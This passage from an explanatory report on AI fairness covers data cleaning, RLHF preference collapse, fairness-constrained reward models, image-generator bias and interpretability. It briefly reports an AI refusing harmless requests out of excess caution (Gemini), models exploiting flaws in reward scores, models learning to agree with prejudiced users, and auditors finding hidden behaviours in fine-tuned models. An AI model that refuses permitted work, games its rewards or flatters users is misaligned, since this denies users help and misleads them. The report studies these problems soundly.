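For age and religion, a developer has to choose between balance and accuracy. Sentences often contain "he" or "she" when the person's sex has nothing to do with the subject, so swapping them does little harm. But writers rarely mention someone's religion unless it matters to the sentence. The checked version could therefore safely change very little, and the basic version produced mostly nonsense.

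### Whether cleaner data makes fairer models

Görge and colleagues tested the effect on models only for gender. They further trained three pretrained models with about 0.6, 1 and 8 billion parameters (Qwen3-0.6B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B) on the cleaned text. They used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones.

Many earlier researchers compared such a model only with the untouched original. That comparison mixes two effects, because further training on any text changes a model, including its scores on bias tests. Görge and colleagues therefore trained another copy on a similar amount of uncleaned text. Only the difference between this copy and the one trained on cleaned text can be credited to the cleaning. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model:

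| Further training | RedditBias (ideal 0) | BBQ (ideal 0) | CrowS-Pairs (ideal 50%) | Stereotypically female jobs | Stereotypically male jobs | HellaSwag accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −4.75 | 0.112 | 64.1% | 0.21 towards women | 0.29 towards men | 60.0% |
| Uncleaned text | −1.16 | 0.016 | 60.3% | 0.10 towards women | 0.30 towards men | 53.6% |
| Cleaned, basic swaps | −1.41 | 0.056 | 63.1% | 0.35 towards women | 0.14 towards women | 54.0% |
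| Cleaned, checked swaps | −1.55 | 0.077 | 62.5% | 0.24 towards women | 0.03 towards men | 54.6% |

The first three columns of scores come from standard bias tests, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the sensible ending for a short passage. Training on uncleaned text gave better results than training on cleaned text on RedditBias, BBQ and CrowS-Pairs, although the cleaned text still seems to have removed two thirds of the untouched model's bias on RedditBias. For the smaller models, cleaned text did better on some tests and worse on others. Small gaps may be due to chance, because the team used one fixed random seed. Nothing in the table suggests that cleaning reduced ability, since HellaSwag accuracy fell in all three trained copies and fell most with uncleaned text.

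The two columns on jobs show a clearer effect. The team had the models complete sentences such as "The nurse is a …" 2,000 times and counted male and female words with the same representation score. With checked swaps, the bias towards men in stereotypically male jobs almost disappeared, but the bias towards women in stereotypically female jobs was larger than with uncleaned text.

Changing sentences about men into sentences about women, but not the reverse, can even out the overall count and still strengthen a stereotype. Suppose a dataset has 70,000 sentences about men, including 7,000 about engineers and 700 about nurses, and 30,000 about women, including 600 about engineers and 3,000 about nurses. Swapping the gender in 20,000 randomly chosen sentences about men leaves 50,000 sentences about each gender, and turns about 2,000 male engineers and 200 male nurses into women. The male share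 of engineers falls from 92% to 66%, but the female share of nurses rises from 81% to 86%. Keeping every original sentence and adding a swapped copy of each would have split both jobs evenly between men and women.

Görge and colleagues also suspect that their 18.7 million tokens of cleaned text were too few to override what the models had learned in pretraining. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide some support for this in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*. They trained base models to unlearn stereotypes, then applied the resulting parameter changes to versions of the same models trained to follow instructions. The changes still reduced bias, which suggests that both versions share biases from pretraining. Cleaning the pretraining data might therefore work better, but Görge and colleagues did not test this because of the expense.

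### Why another study reports better results

In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) swapped the gendered words in news commentary and had Llama 3 8B rewrite each sentence with more context, so that it read more naturally. They discarded the 30% of rewritten sentences for which the smaller target model's uncertainty about the meaning was highest, then trained that model on the rest. They report that this reduced gender bias with little loss of language ability.

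The bias score below is the percentage of cases in which the model ranks a stereotype above its opposite, so 50 is ideal. The language score is the percentage in which it ranks a meaningful continuation above a meaningless one.

| Model | Version | Bias score | Language score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Untouched | 59.95 | 79.87 |
| BERT | Plain swaps | 58.55 | 68.41 |
| BERT | Swaps with added context | 57.75 | 78.67 |
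| GPT-2 | Untouched | 63.17 | 77.46 |
| GPT-2 | Plain swaps | 57.34 | 69.61 |
| GPT-2 | Swaps with added context | 56.13 | 75.25 |

The added context clearly protected language ability, since BERT lost 11 points with plain swaps but only about one with the richer sentences. The evidence on bias is weaker. Parihar and colleagues did not train a model on the unswapped news text, so some of the improvement may come from further training alone, as it did in the Görge experiment. The rewriting could also have reduced bias by itself, because Llama's developers had already trained it to avoid offensive text. Training a copy of the model on rewritten but unswapped sentences would show whether it did.

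The models also differ. BERT and GPT-2 date from 2018 and 2019 and are much smaller than Llama 3.1 8B, so a modest amount of new text may change them more. Both teams also tested Llama 3.2 1B, and those results are easier to reconcile. In the Görge experiment, its CrowS-Pairs score was 61.6% after training on text with checked swaps and 64.4% after training on uncleaned text, a small improvement that holds under the stricter comparison.

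The choice of test can also make a method look better than it is. As a baseline, Liu and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on counterfactual sentences from StereoSet. Its bias score on other StereoSet sentences fell from 65 to 48, where 50 is neutral, but its score for religious bias on CrowS-Pairs rose from 70 to 71. The same training moved Llama 3 8B from 60 to 40 on gender, so it favoured the opposite of the stereotype. Developers should therefore test on sentences unlike those used in training and check each group separately.

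### Size, language and cost

The K2 Team pretrained its largest model on about 300,000 times as many tokens as Small Heap contains. If gendered words were as common in that data as in Small Heap, about 150 billion sentences would need checking, which is more than people can do. At ten seconds a sentence, one person would need about 1,400 hours to check even the 510,000 in Small Heap.

Language models could do much of the work of making training data fairer. The K2 Team's synthetic data shows that a well-funded team can use models to process text on the scale required. The main obstacle is cost, which a developer can reduce by using a small classifier for most sentences and a larger model for doubtful ones. But the number of errors also grows with the amount of data. If a filter wrongly deletes 1% of 150 billion sentences, it deletes 1.5 billion, and nobody will read enough of them to notice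 if one dialect is disappearing.

Görge and colleagues worked only in English, where swapping one word is often enough. In Spanish, changing "el médico cansado" (the tired doctor) to the feminine "la médica cansada" alters all three words. Researchers have built methods for such languages, but each language still needs its own word lists and reviewers who know which words are insulting or ambiguous.

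Many languages also have too little text to make up a balanced share of the training data. If a developer had 100 million tokens in a language and wanted it to make up 1% of a 15-trillion-token run, the model would have to train on every sentence 1,500 times and would probably memorise many of them. Translating English text adds variety, but the model then learns mostly what English speakers chose to write about. New writing by native speakers would be better, but it is slow and expensive to produce.

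Curation needs people with the right experience as well as money. Görge and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly involve the groups that might be affected when labelling stereotypes. They also handled one characteristic at a time, so the pipeline would miss a stereotype specific to older Muslim women, for example. Adding combinations quickly becomes unwieldy, since two sexes, three age groups and five religions already make 30 groups.

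### Using sensitive data to find bias

A developer can count the word "Muslim" in a text without knowing anyone's religion, but has to know which applicants are Muslim to find out whether a CV screener rejects qualified Muslims more often than other qualified applicants. EU law puts religion, ethnic origin, health, sexual orientation and political opinions among the "special categories" of personal data, and prohibits using them unless a specific exception applies. Sex and age are not special categories, so the ordinary data protection rules cover them.

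The AI Act originally made an exception for bias detection only for providers of high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), extended it in July 2026 to companies that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. A chatbot developer can now rely on it too, if a bias is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The use of sensitive data must be strictly necessary, and the developer must:

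- establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work
- limit re-use of the data and protect it, for example by replacing names with codes
- control and document access
- keep the data from other parties
- delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first
- record why it needed the data

The stated reason for the extension is that bias can arise outside high-risk systems, for example in tools that score applications for public permits. Pingen's *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards* reports that the wider exception was a central concern in the data protection authorities' joint opinion on the proposal in January 2026. The European Disability Forum (EDF, 2026) objects that the change makes sensitive data easier to use instead of placing stronger duties on developers, and calls this especially dangerous for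 groups that already face discrimination. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, also counts the change among those that weaken or complicate safeguards.

The disability forum is right that the extension explicitly creates no new duty, so a chatbot developer can choose not to check the data for bias. Providers of high-risk systems do have a duty to check, but the same regulation postponed it. The privacy objection is harder to judge. The conditions are strict as written, but much depends on whether regulators enforce them.

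The conditions also limit what developers can learn. Tests with paired prompts use invented people, so real sensitive data would not be strictly necessary for them. A developer that does need real data must keep it from other parties and later delete it, which makes it hard for an outside auditor to repeat the test. Even with permission, a developer may still lack the data, because applicants may decline to state their religion or health, and most web pages in a pretraining corpus have no record of who wrote them.

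## Making preference training fairer

Preference datasets are far smaller than pretraining corpora, and developers often commission them, so they can choose the judges and ask about their backgrounds. But the standard method combines all the judges' preferences into a single score, and the training that follows can make the model produce the majority's preferred kind of answer almost every time, even when the majority was modest.

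### How averaging silences a minority

Suppose 100 raters compare answers A and B, and 70 prefer A. The reward model fits this result when it scores A higher than B by d = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points. Information about the minority's preference is not lost at this stage, because the size of the gap reflects the 70–30 split.

The minority loses out when the main model trains on the scores. Training raises the average reward and subtracts a penalty for departing from the original model:

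average reward − β × (distance from the original model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and β is the weight of the penalty. For two answers, the best achievable result is:

new odds of A over B = original odds × e^(d/β)

If the original model gave both answers equally often and β is 0.1, the new odds are about 4,800 to 1, so the trained model gives A about 99.98% of the time. The table applies the same formula to other majorities, again starting from even odds.

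| Raters who prefer A | Model gives A, β = 1 | Model gives A, β = 0.5 | Model gives A, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | over 99.99% |

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the extreme case preference collapse. With no penalty for departing from the original model, the trained model gives A every time, even if only 51% of raters prefer it. A penalty weight of 1 reproduces the raters' split only if the original model was evenly balanced. If that model already gave A 90% of the time, the formula yields 95%, although only 70% of raters prefer A.

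The same problem arises without a reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains directly on the pairs, implicitly scores each answer. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives this score as β times the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed the answer's probability. Fitting a 70–30 split therefore leads to the same lopsided odds. Real training runs often stop before reaching those odds, which softens the effect, but they still move towards them.

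Whether collapse does harm depends on the question. If 70 raters chose a correct sum and 30 a wrong one, the model should always give the correct sum. On a matter of taste or values, both collapse and reproducing the split have drawbacks. If 70 of 100 users prefer answer A and 30 prefer B, a model that always gives A pleases 70 of them, while one that randomly gives A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time pleases 58 on average (0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30). The second model gives people in the minority the answer they prefer 30% of the time instead of never, but it gives people in the majority theirs only 70% of the time instead of always.

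Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the usual penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the best achievable model matches the reward model's percentages exactly. The unrestricted version sometimes made Llama 2 7B produce broken text, such as one word repeated endlessly. A version restricted to natural-sounding answers brought the model's distribution closer to the reward model's, by 29% for Llama 2 7B and 41% for the smaller OPT-1.3B on the team's own measure. Both models are small and old by current standards.

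### Whose preferences reward models learn

Outsiders usually cannot find out who a company's raters were, but they can test open reward models. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) examined seven, mostly with data gathered in the third quarter of 2024. Elle had each model score every possible answer to questions from US opinion surveys, converted the scores into percentages, and compared these with the real answers of 60 demographic groups.

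The overall match with people depended mainly on the model. But the seven models tended to match the same groups best, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 (1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 no relationship). They most closely matched people from the American South and people with less formal education, and were a weaker match for some religious groups and people with more extreme political views. The models' rankings were most similar for income groups, with a correlation of 0.91, and only weakly related for ethnic groups, at 0.3.

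This does not mean that the raters were Southerners, because a reward model that barely distinguishes between the answers will give them similar percentages, and so may look closest to whichever group is most divided. Elle also did not train chatbots on these reward models, so it is unclear how much of the pattern would reach users.

The results on stereotypes varied more. On BBQ, the question-answering test described earlier, one reward model never preferred "unknown", even when the text did not contain the answer. All seven reward models did worse on questions about disabled people than on questions about some other groups. Elle also tried three wordings of a prompt telling the models which group's views to adopt, and found no reliable improvement. A developer that lacks raters from some group probably can't make up for it by describing the group in a prompt.

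### Learning each group's preferences separately

If each group of like-minded raters had its own reward model, no group could outvote another. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, tested this with 60 simulated raters, of whom 20 preferred concise answers, 20 preferred detailed ones and 20 preferred technical ones. The raters made 971 comparisons across 20 prompts. A program sorted them into three clusters without access to their true groups, and the team trained a small reward model on each cluster. The table shows the percentage of held-out raters' choices that the reward models predicted correctly.

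| Group | One shared reward model | Separate reward models |
|---|---|---|
| "Majority" | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| First "minority" | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Second "minority" | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| All raters | 46.9% | 67.9% |
| Gap between best and worst group | 15.9 points | 9.6 points |

The overall gain is large, but the shared model was a very weak baseline, scoring below the 50% expected from random guessing between two options. The narrowing of the gap is also uncertain, since the test covered only about 240 comparisons, or roughly 80 per group. Because each group had 20 raters, the experiment provides little evidence about a minority that is heavily outnumbered. The groups also differed only in the style they liked, not in demographics or values.

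A developer that uses separate reward models also has to know which one suits each user. It can ask users how long they want answers to be, but giving each group the answers it prefers on politics or religion would mean telling people what they already believe.

### Fairness Aware Reward Optimization

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, keep a single reward model and add a fairness condition to its training. Their method, FARO, starts from the ordinary loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

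loss = average of −ln(p)

Here p is the probability that the reward model assigned to the rater's choice, calculated from the gap in scores as described earlier. The loss is 0.13 if the preferred answer scores two points higher than the other answer, and 2.13 if it scores two points lower.

FARO then needs a group label for each comparison, such as the sex of the user or of the person mentioned in the prompt. It calculates q, the average of p, for each group. The version based on demographic parity (equal rates across groups) requires that, for every group i:

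|q₁ − qᵢ| ≤ γ

The reward model must predict people's choices about equally well in every group, within a tolerance γ. Group 1 is the fixed reference, so 30 groups need 29 comparisons instead of 435. However, two other groups can then differ by up to 2γ.

Other versions cover equalized odds and counterfactual fairness. The "counterfactual" version compares groups among people who share a permitted characteristic, such as age. This is weaker than counterfactual fairness as defined earlier, because it does not measure how the same person would have fared as a member of another group.

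The next step combines accuracy and fairness in one quantity:

total = loss + λ × (gap − γ)

The penalty weight λ starts at zero, so the first round is ordinary training. After each round, λ rises if the gap is above the tolerance and falls if it is below, but always stays between zero and a cap. For example, if the tolerance is 0.02 and λ changes by five times the difference between the gap and the tolerance, a gap of 0.10 raises λ from 0 to 0.4. A gap of 0.05 in the next round raises λ to 0.55, and a gap of 0.01 in the round after that lowers it to 0.50. The developer chooses a tolerance and does not have to guess the right penalty in advance.

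Choi and colleagues prove a limit on how far the gap in the wider population can exceed the tolerance. The limit has three parts:

- error from imperfect training within each round
- error that shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds
- sampling error that shrinks with the square root of the size of the smallest group

More computing power reduces the first two, but only more data from the smallest group reduces the third. A group's average can easily be 5 percentage points off by chance with 100 comparisons, while the typical error with 10,000 is at most half a point.

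Choi and colleagues also prove that a language model trained on the constrained rewards will be at least as fair as one trained on ordinary rewards, within the same margin of error. However, their proof of the limit relies on convexity, a mathematical property that neural networks generally lack, so it gives good reason for optimism about a real language model but not a guarantee. The proof also covers only the gap between labelled groups. If raters in every group like a stereotype equally well, the reward model can learn it and still meet the constraint.

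The first test did not involve language. The team trained models to predict from US census survey data whether people had jobs.

| Method | Accuracy | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | .877 ± .019 | .037 ± .026 | .112 ± .132 |
| Adjusted after training | .879 ± .014 | .026 ± .021 | .109 ± .105 |
| FARO, parity version | .889 ± .013 | .007 ± .005 | .111 ± .071 |
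| FARO, equalized-odds version | .884 ± .019 | .012 ± .010 | .073 ± .037 |

The parity version cut the parity gap from 3.7 percentage points to 0.7. Accuracy rose, but within the margins of error, so there was no measurable loss of accuracy. The equalized-odds gap barely changed, so the developer still has to choose a fairness criterion.

For language models, the team trained reward models on PRISM, a collection of preference judgements that records who the raters were. The table shows the parity version's results on BBQ questions whose text does not contain the answer.

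| Model | Accuracy, before → after | Bias score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 63.91% → 63.20% | 14.73 → 6.81 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 42.14% → 46.55% | 11.91 → 9.15 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 58.97% → 59.18% | 11.44 → 9.11 |

Bias fell in all three models with little or no loss of accuracy. But the "before" model is the original language model, not one with an ordinary reward model trained on PRISM, so some of the improvement may come from the new preference data and not from the constraint. In a second test, the reward model picked the least toxic of ten generated answers. Toxicity fell substantially for Gemma and slightly for the other two.

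The largest of these models has about 4 billion parameters, roughly a hundredth as many as the largest K2-Horizon model. In the main tests, the reward model only chose among finished answers. A company would use it to steer a long training run, which gives the main model many chances to exploit flaws in the scores. The strongest models already make almost no errors on BBQ's questions, so BBQ could not show a benefit for them. Researchers would need to test FARO on open-ended output from a large model, against an ordinary reward model trained on the same data.

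### When a correction goes too far

The best-known case of overcorrection is Gemini's inaccurate historical images, mentioned earlier. MobileSyrup reported that their subjects included Nazi-era German soldiers and the US Founding Fathers. Google stopped the generator from producing pictures of people in February 2024, about three weeks after its launch.

In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) explained that the company had tuned the feature to avoid violent or sexual images and depictions of real people. The company also wanted it to show a range of people when, for example, someone asked for football players. But the tuning did not account for requests that clearly should not produce a range. Raghavan wrote that a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should produce what the user asked for. The model also became so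 cautious over time that it refused some harmless prompts.

Michigan Public (2024) described this as a fine-tuning error, but Google did not say whether it had used preference training, extra instructions added to users' prompts, or both. The difference matters because a developer can change an added instruction in minutes but may need another round of training to remove a learned preference.

In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured how instructions to show diverse people affect the factual accuracy of generated images. They had DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 draw participants in historical events with and without these instructions, then compared the faces with records from Wikipedia. In a test of 756 cases, the instructions reduced factual accuracy by an average of 11.03%.

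With one of the diversity instructions, the share of racial groups that DALL·E 3 correctly showed as present or absent fell from 64.9% to 56.4%. Much of this loss was avoidable, because the share rose to 69.5%, higher than with no instruction, when a language model first looked up who had taken part and added the facts to the prompt. DALL·E 3 also made many mistakes without the instruction. These are old models, and about 7% of the historical labels that people checked were wrong, so the exact figures matter less than the direction of the changes.

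Part of the conflict between factual accuracy and fairness is unavoidable. If a historical group consisted only of men and a generator draws women in half of its single-person portraits, at least half of the portraits are wrong. *Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins* (2025) proves a more general trade-off between the two and scores models by how close they come to the best possible combination. It also tests models separately on questions that need an accurate answer and questions that call for diversity.

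The hard part is getting a model to tell the two kinds of request apart. *MMDT* (2025) tests for "overkill fairness" using 46 historical groups whose members all belonged to one race or one gender. *FairImagen* (2025) found that its correction method and a rival one drew more women in historically male roles, and that stronger correction also changed backgrounds and styles. FairPro, the method in *Aligned but Stereotypical* (2025), keeps what the user specified and varies the rest. For the prompt "a male art teacher", it keeps the teacher male but varies ethnicity and clothing.

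### What image generators do now

Two years after the Gemini episode, image generators had largely gone back to showing white people when a prompt didn't specify race. For *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) generated 3,200 images in January 2026 with Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT Image 1.5, using four prompts, including "a person" and "someone". A face-analysis program classified 96.4% of the people as white.

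| | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 95.9% | 96.9% |
| Black | 0% | 2.4% |
| Asian | 0% | 0.4% |
| Women, all four prompts | 93.7% | 29.4% |
| Women, "a human being" | 86.5% | 0.8% |
| Women, "someone" | 99.5% | 72.5% |

The program's labels are only estimates of how a face looks, but labeling errors could hardly explain such lopsided results. The opposite defaults for sex suggest that the developers' choices matter a lot. Balestrio used the interfaces for software developers, so the consumer apps, which may add their own instructions, could behave differently.

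Generated pictures of people at work also underrepresent women. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) examined 8,000 images of 20 occupations from four generations of Stable Diffusion. Men appeared in 76.4% of them, and women's share was on average 20 to 46 percentage points below their share of the US workforce. Later versions were not reliably better. A small comparison found less bias in OpenAI's GPT-image-1 for four of five occupations.

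Even when users specify a group, image generators portray some groups more favourably than others. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 generators, including GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2, with prompts that did not mention looks. In every generator, white faces scored higher on average than Black and Nigerian faces on both of the paper's main automated measures of attractiveness.

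These measures could themselves be biased, so the team also applied them to photographs of real people. On one measure, the gap between white and Black faces was 0.23 standard deviations in photographs and 0.61 in generated images. The generators therefore seem to add bias. A developer who only counts how often each group appears would not notice this bias.

### Raters, labels and political pressure

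Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, review public reporting on the people who produce preference data. Large AI companies often hire these raters through outside vendors, which may concentrate them in a few regions, pay them little and charge the companies much more than the raters receive. Raters who share a region, an employer and instructions may also share biases. In one of the paper's illustrations, 1,000 raters in clusters of 200, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each cluster, provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters.

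A small bias shared by raters can have a large effect on the trained model. Suppose stress or fatigue makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to prefer a certain kind of answer, and this affects a fifth of all judgements. A 50–50 split would become 53–47. With a penalty weight of 0.1 and even starting odds, the trained model would then give that kind of answer 77% of the time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this bias as a hypothesis, and most evidence of strain among such workers comes from content moderation, not preference rating.

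Recruiting a broader range of raters costs more, mainly because of the smallest groups. Suppose a comparison costs 50 cents and a developer wants 10,000 from a group that makes up 1% of its raters. Random recruitment would take a million comparisons and cost $500,000. Recruiting members of the group directly would cost $5,000 plus the expense of finding them, but the developer has to know who belongs to the group. Using a language model as the judge is cheaper, and the Apertus team did this, but Choi and colleagues cite research in which such judges showed prejudices similar to people's.

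FARO and similar methods need demographic information, which few preference datasets include. A developer can ask raters for it, though they may decline, or use a program to guess it, which introduces errors. In the EU, the strict conditions on sensitive data described earlier apply to labels such as religion and ethnic origin. The developer must also decide whether to use the demographic group of the rater, the user or a person mentioned in the prompt.

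Ratings from ordinary users are plentiful and almost free, but people tend to reward answers that please them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe earlier research on human preference data, which found that people are more likely to prefer answers that match their views. A model trained on such ratings may learn to agree with a prejudiced user. Image generators may have a similar problem. Alvero and colleagues suggest that tuning generators towards images that users find appealing is one reason to expect unusually attractive faces. In their study, human raters found the faces from all 23 generators more attractive than photographs of real people.

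Political pressure comes from both sides. During the Gemini episode, Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reported that the generator had often downplayed or ignored white people. WSVN's *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity* noted that, without filters, image generators are more likely to show lighter-skinned men. Both criticisms are well founded, and better handling of historical prompts would address much of the first without making the second worse. But when a prompt doesn't specify what people should look like, the critics want different defaults, and rater data cannot decide between them. A company that sells to the US government also has to consider the 2025 order against "ideological agendas", so it may find it safer to keep a skewed default than to defend a correction.

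## Explaining a model that was trained in the usual way

A model may still treat two groups differently after its developer has cleaned the data and adjusted the preference training. To find out why, the developer of a standard transformer has to rely on after-the-fact explanations, extracted from a finished model that wasn't designed to provide them. An explanation is faithful if it identifies what caused the output. Many explanations are plausible without being faithful, and it usually takes an experiment to tell the difference.

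### Finding the words that matter

Input attribution gives each word in a prompt a score for its influence on the output. One common method calculates how much the probability of the output would change if the numbers representing a word changed slightly. An employer could use input attribution to check whether an applicant's name received a high score when the model rejected the application.

A low score does not prove that a word's meaning was irrelevant. If a CV contains both "Emily" and "she", removing only one of them may not change the output, even if the model relies on the applicant's sex. High scores can also be puzzling. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) cites earlier research in which seemingly unimportant words had a disproportionate influence on a model's output.

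Goethals and colleagues test the model more directly by changing the prompt until the output changes. For a model that approves loans, this kind of test might show that the applicant would have received the loan if they had asked for $16,000 less. Generated text is harder to test because it is not a yes or a no, and the same prompt can produce different text each time. The team therefore runs each prompt several times and has a separate classifier label every output.

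In one example, two small models wrote news stories from the headline "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation". The procedure had four steps:

1. Run the headline ten times and count the stories that the classifier labels right-leaning. Both models produced eight, which was above the chosen threshold of five.
2. Replace one word with an underscore, run the headline ten more times and count again. Repeat this for every word.
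3. Record each word whose removal brings the count below five. Each of these words is an explanation.
4. Test pairs of the remaining words, then larger sets, until there are five explanations or 60 seconds have passed.

| Model | Words hidden | Right-leaning stories out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | "RFK" | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | "accusation" and "after" together | 3 |
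| OLMo 2 1B | None | 8 |
| OLMo 2 1B | "Trump", "Democrat" or "accusation" | 0 |
| OLMo 2 1B | "challenges" or "to" | 1 |

With only ten runs, some results could be luck. If a headline leads to right-leaning stories 60% of the time and hiding a word makes no difference, the count would still fall below five about 17% of the time, so a ten-word headline would yield one or two false explanations. Luck could explain Llama's threes, but hardly OLMo's zeros. Hiding the word "to" probably does change what OLMo writes, but a developer can learn little from that.

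The stronger evidence comes from headlines the team had not yet analysed. OLMo wrote right-leaning stories for 38.3% of randomly chosen headlines, and for 49.8% of headlines containing many of the 20 words that appeared most consistently in explanations. When the team replaced those words with synonyms, such as "Israeli prime minister" for "Netanyahu", the figure fell to 31.4%. A developer can therefore use the explanations to predict and change what a model does. But the explanations reflect both the model and the classifier. If the classifier wrongly labels most stories about Netanyahu as right-leaning, his name will appear as a cause of bias in the model.

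### Looking inside the model

As text passes through a transformer, each layer calculates a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from the activations, such as an applicant's sex. If the probe is right for 98% of CVs, the activations contain information about sex. But the model may use this information only to write "she" later on, not to choose whom to interview. To find out, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the decision changes.

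Probes also find only what researchers think to look for. Sparse autoencoders have a wider scope. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of patterns and rewrites the activations as a sum of a few of them:

activations = strength₁ × pattern₁ + strength₂ × pattern₂ + … + error

The dictionary is trained to keep both the error and the number of patterns low. People, or another model, then read the texts in which a pattern is strong and give it a name, such as "legal language". Because of the error, a developer who studies the patterns is studying an approximation of the model, and the cause of a rare or subtle behaviour may be in the part that the dictionary leaves out.

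All these tools can also find structure where there is none. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to emotional scenes, because it tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. With 10,000 spots and a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, about ten would appear active by chance.

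Attribution methods, probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal tests have produced plausible explanations for untrained networks with random parameters. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test every explanation against explicit alternatives and to state how uncertain it is. One simple check is to run the same tool on an untrained copy of the model. If it produces an equally convincing explanation, the developer should not rely on its explanation of the trained model.

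### Whether single neurons are readable

A neuron is a unit inside a layer that outputs a single number. Sparse autoencoders became popular because individual neurons seemed impossible to interpret. Anthropic (2023) wrote that many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs, such as one in the image model Inception v1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons to give each concept its own uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts.

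In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire who had helped establish this view, argued that it was mostly wrong. Newsroom America (2026) reported that the cat-and-car neuron detected a V shape shared by cats and cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023 an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

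Cammarata thinks most of the apparent mixing comes from how neurons grow during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The essay presents all this as a working hypothesis, and its percentages depend on what counts as one job.

Measurements by other researchers support this view. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that neurons describe a model's computations about as compactly as the patterns from sparse autoencoders. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper to Cammarata's essay, in November 2026. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron outputs in one Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons,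 which another model could use to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage. They acknowledge that some neurons do mix meanings.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, studied what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the word "John" in text about both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Its contribution is the same in both contexts, although it looks incoherent when judged by its inputs. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

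If these findings hold up, developers can study the parts of an existing model directly, without a dictionary that leaves an error. They would also have less reason to pretrain a new model with a layer of human-named concepts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

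A model with readable neurons does not necessarily give readable explanations, because so many neurons contribute to each answer. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest neurons per layer for each token. In a model with 40 such layers, that would be 12,800 neuron outputs for a single token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 20 times as many as the smallest. Somebody still has to condense thousands of small contributions into a reason that a person can follow, and that reason may not be faithful to what the model computed.

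Critics quoted by Newsroom America were harsher. Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings are understood. The November measurements partly address Potts's criticism but do little to address Hilton's, because explaining single neurons is only a small part of explaining a model. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that it is also unclear whether the results apply to commercial models with unpublished architectures. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to decompose models completely and now concentrates on work that could be useful within 18 months, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*.

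### How written reasoning arises

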